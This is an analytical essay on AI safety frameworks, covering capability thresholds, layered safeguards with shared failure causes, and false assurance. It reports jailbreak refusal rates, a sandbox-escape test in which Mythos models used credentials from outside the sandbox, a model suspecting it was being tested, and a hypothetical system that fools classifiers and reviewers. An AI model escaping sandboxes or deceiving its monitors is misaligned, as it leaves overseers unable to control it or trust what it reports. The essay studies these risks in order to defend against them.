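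The company had a good reason not to wait for proof, because a week earlier it had admitted noticing a previous significant acceleration only afterwards. METR, which saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

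The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's later estimate, which ranged from 1.5 to 2.8. No one could have measured precisely enough to settle the question by the day a decision was due. Acting on a forecast makes sense in that position, but a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check. As Zinner notes, the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them.

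Applying safeguards as a precaution therefore shifts much of the judgement from whether a model has crossed a capability threshold to whether the safeguards would hold if it had. This is an improvement, because a mistake about the threshold leads to some unnecessary restrictions instead of an unguarded model. But developers design each set of safeguards for a limited range of ability, so someone still needs an upper bound on the model's abilities to know that it isn't above that range.

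### Layers and shared causes

Developers usually respond to doubts about one safeguard by adding others. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. A second safeguard that detected repeated attempts could stop that person well before the twentieth.

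If three layers each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time. However, a single cause may defeat all of them. If c is the chance of such a cause, f is each layer's failure rate without it and n is the number of layers, the chance that everything fails is:

c + (1 − c) × f^n

If there is a 5 percent chance that a shared cause defeats every layer, the total chance of failure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent. That is about 51 times the 0.1 percent chance for independent layers, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

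| Defence | Chance of a shared cause | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, each failing 10% of the time | 0% | 0.1% |
| The same three layers | 5% | 5.1% |
| Four layers, each failing 10% of the time | 5% | 5.0% |
| Three layers, each failing 5% of the time | 5% | 5.0% |
| Three layers, each failing 10% of the time | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Adding a fourth layer or making every layer twice as reliable barely helps. Halving the chance of a shared cause nearly halves the total.

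Theft is one such cause, because Anthropic's four layers against misuse all depend on the company controlling how people use the model. Someone who copies the weights to their own computer avoids all four, which is why level 3 also includes measures against theft. Layers may also share a weakness if developers build them from similar models. Anthropic's monitoring plan, for example, included a small Claude model to scan conversations and a larger one to examine anything suspicious. A disguised request that gets past one might also get past the other.

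Rising general capability may also cause safeguards to fail together, especially when they have to contain the system itself. A system that understood its monitors well might word its messages to satisfy a classifier, split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces, and give a human reviewer a convincing explanation. One improvement in its abilities would weaken all three layers. If each layer's failure rate rose from 10 to 30 percent, the chance that all three failed would rise from 0.1 to 2.7 percent, even if their failures were otherwise independent.

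To discover this, the developer would have to attack all the layers at once instead of testing each one separately, and even then she could test only against the people and models available at the time. She can reduce the danger by choosing layers that fail for different reasons. A physical limit on outgoing network traffic, for example, doesn't weaken when the model becomes more persuasive.

### When one failure is enough

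Yampolskiy objects that reducing the failure rate is the wrong aim for general AI. In ordinary computer security, defenders try to stop most attacks and repair the damage from the rest. A bank that stops 99.9 percent of attempted fraud is doing well. But he argues that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be an existential catastrophe, so its safeguards must never fail. If three layers of safeguards have a 0.1 percent chance of failing together on each of 1,000 independent occasions, the chance of at least one complete failure is about 63 percent.

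When a safeguard against misuse fails, harm often doesn't follow. In the laboratory trial, people used unfiltered models for eight weeks, and about 95 percent of them still didn't complete the core tasks. A criminal who gets one forbidden answer from a model has many steps left and may fail or get caught at any of them, which gives the developer time to find the jailbreak and patch it. This offers less protection against a skilled team that is missing only one piece of information.

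This reply doesn't work for a system that could permanently escape human control, because nobody could patch anything afterwards. Even then, lower odds of failure are worth having. If the layers failed together only 0.01 percent of the time, the chance of a failure in 1,000 opportunities would be about 10 percent instead of 63 percent. Yampolskiy's objection is a strong reason not to run such a system while the odds are anything like these, but the safeguards would still be worth keeping if someone ran it anyway.

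### Routes that no safeguard covers

The list of capabilities that safeguards cover may also be incomplete, especially for a general system. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by AI systems, and OpenAI's Astra safeguards concern cyberattacks.

Suppose the listed routes account for 90 percent of the total risk, and the safeguards eliminate 99 percent of that part. The remaining risk is 10.9 percent of the original total, with 10 points from unlisted routes and 0.9 from listed ones. Perfect safeguards on the listed routes would lower it only to 10 percent. The benefit is even smaller if people or systems that find one route blocked switch to another.

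Models can also use a guarded ability during an unrelated task. Anthropic tested this in a deliberately weakened sandbox with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. A filter on users' requests for hacking help would not prevent this, because no user has asked for such help. The lower rate suggests that Anthropic has reduced the model's propensity to escape. However, Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

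Developers can cover more risks by basing a threshold on a system's role and access rather than its skill. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act alone and conceal their actions. Restricting these systems' access helps against many methods of sabotage, including some that nobody has thought of.

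Another response is to protect the target. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers says each round has left fewer and subtler ones. Once Mozilla fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it, whatever AI system they have. But the same engineer says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results, so the earlier rounds evidently missed a lot.

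Anthropic's threshold for automated research can also serve as a general warning, because faster AI progress could bring the other dangerous abilities sooner. It is the policy's closest equivalent to a general capability threshold, and it has been one of the hardest to apply.

### False assurance

Partial safeguards can do harm if people respond to them by taking risks they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster without safeguards and a 10 percent chance with them. If a company runs three such systems instead of one because it has the safeguards, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27 percent, which is higher than the 20 percent chance from running one system without safeguards.

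Safeguards influence decisions about whether to release a model. The US government lifted its June 2026 limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers that block more cybersecurity tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. That may well have been the right decision, since one purpose of a safeguard is to make a useful model safe enough to release. But it makes any mistake about how well the classifiers work more harmful.

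Whether partial safeguards increase risk overall depends on what companies would do without them. Competition gives companies strong reasons to release models even without safeguards. Anthropic credits its original policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. If companies would otherwise have released the same models with weaker protection, the safeguards have probably reduced the risk. Partial safeguards are more worrying for future systems that companies might otherwise hold back.

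Companies can limit false assurance by stating exactly what a safeguard covers. Outsiders can test a claim like "this filter stops most amateurs from getting help with known biological weapons", but not "this model is safe". Companies can also publish how much risk they think remains, though doing so doesn't oblige them to act on it. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The same document announced the release of its most capable model yet.
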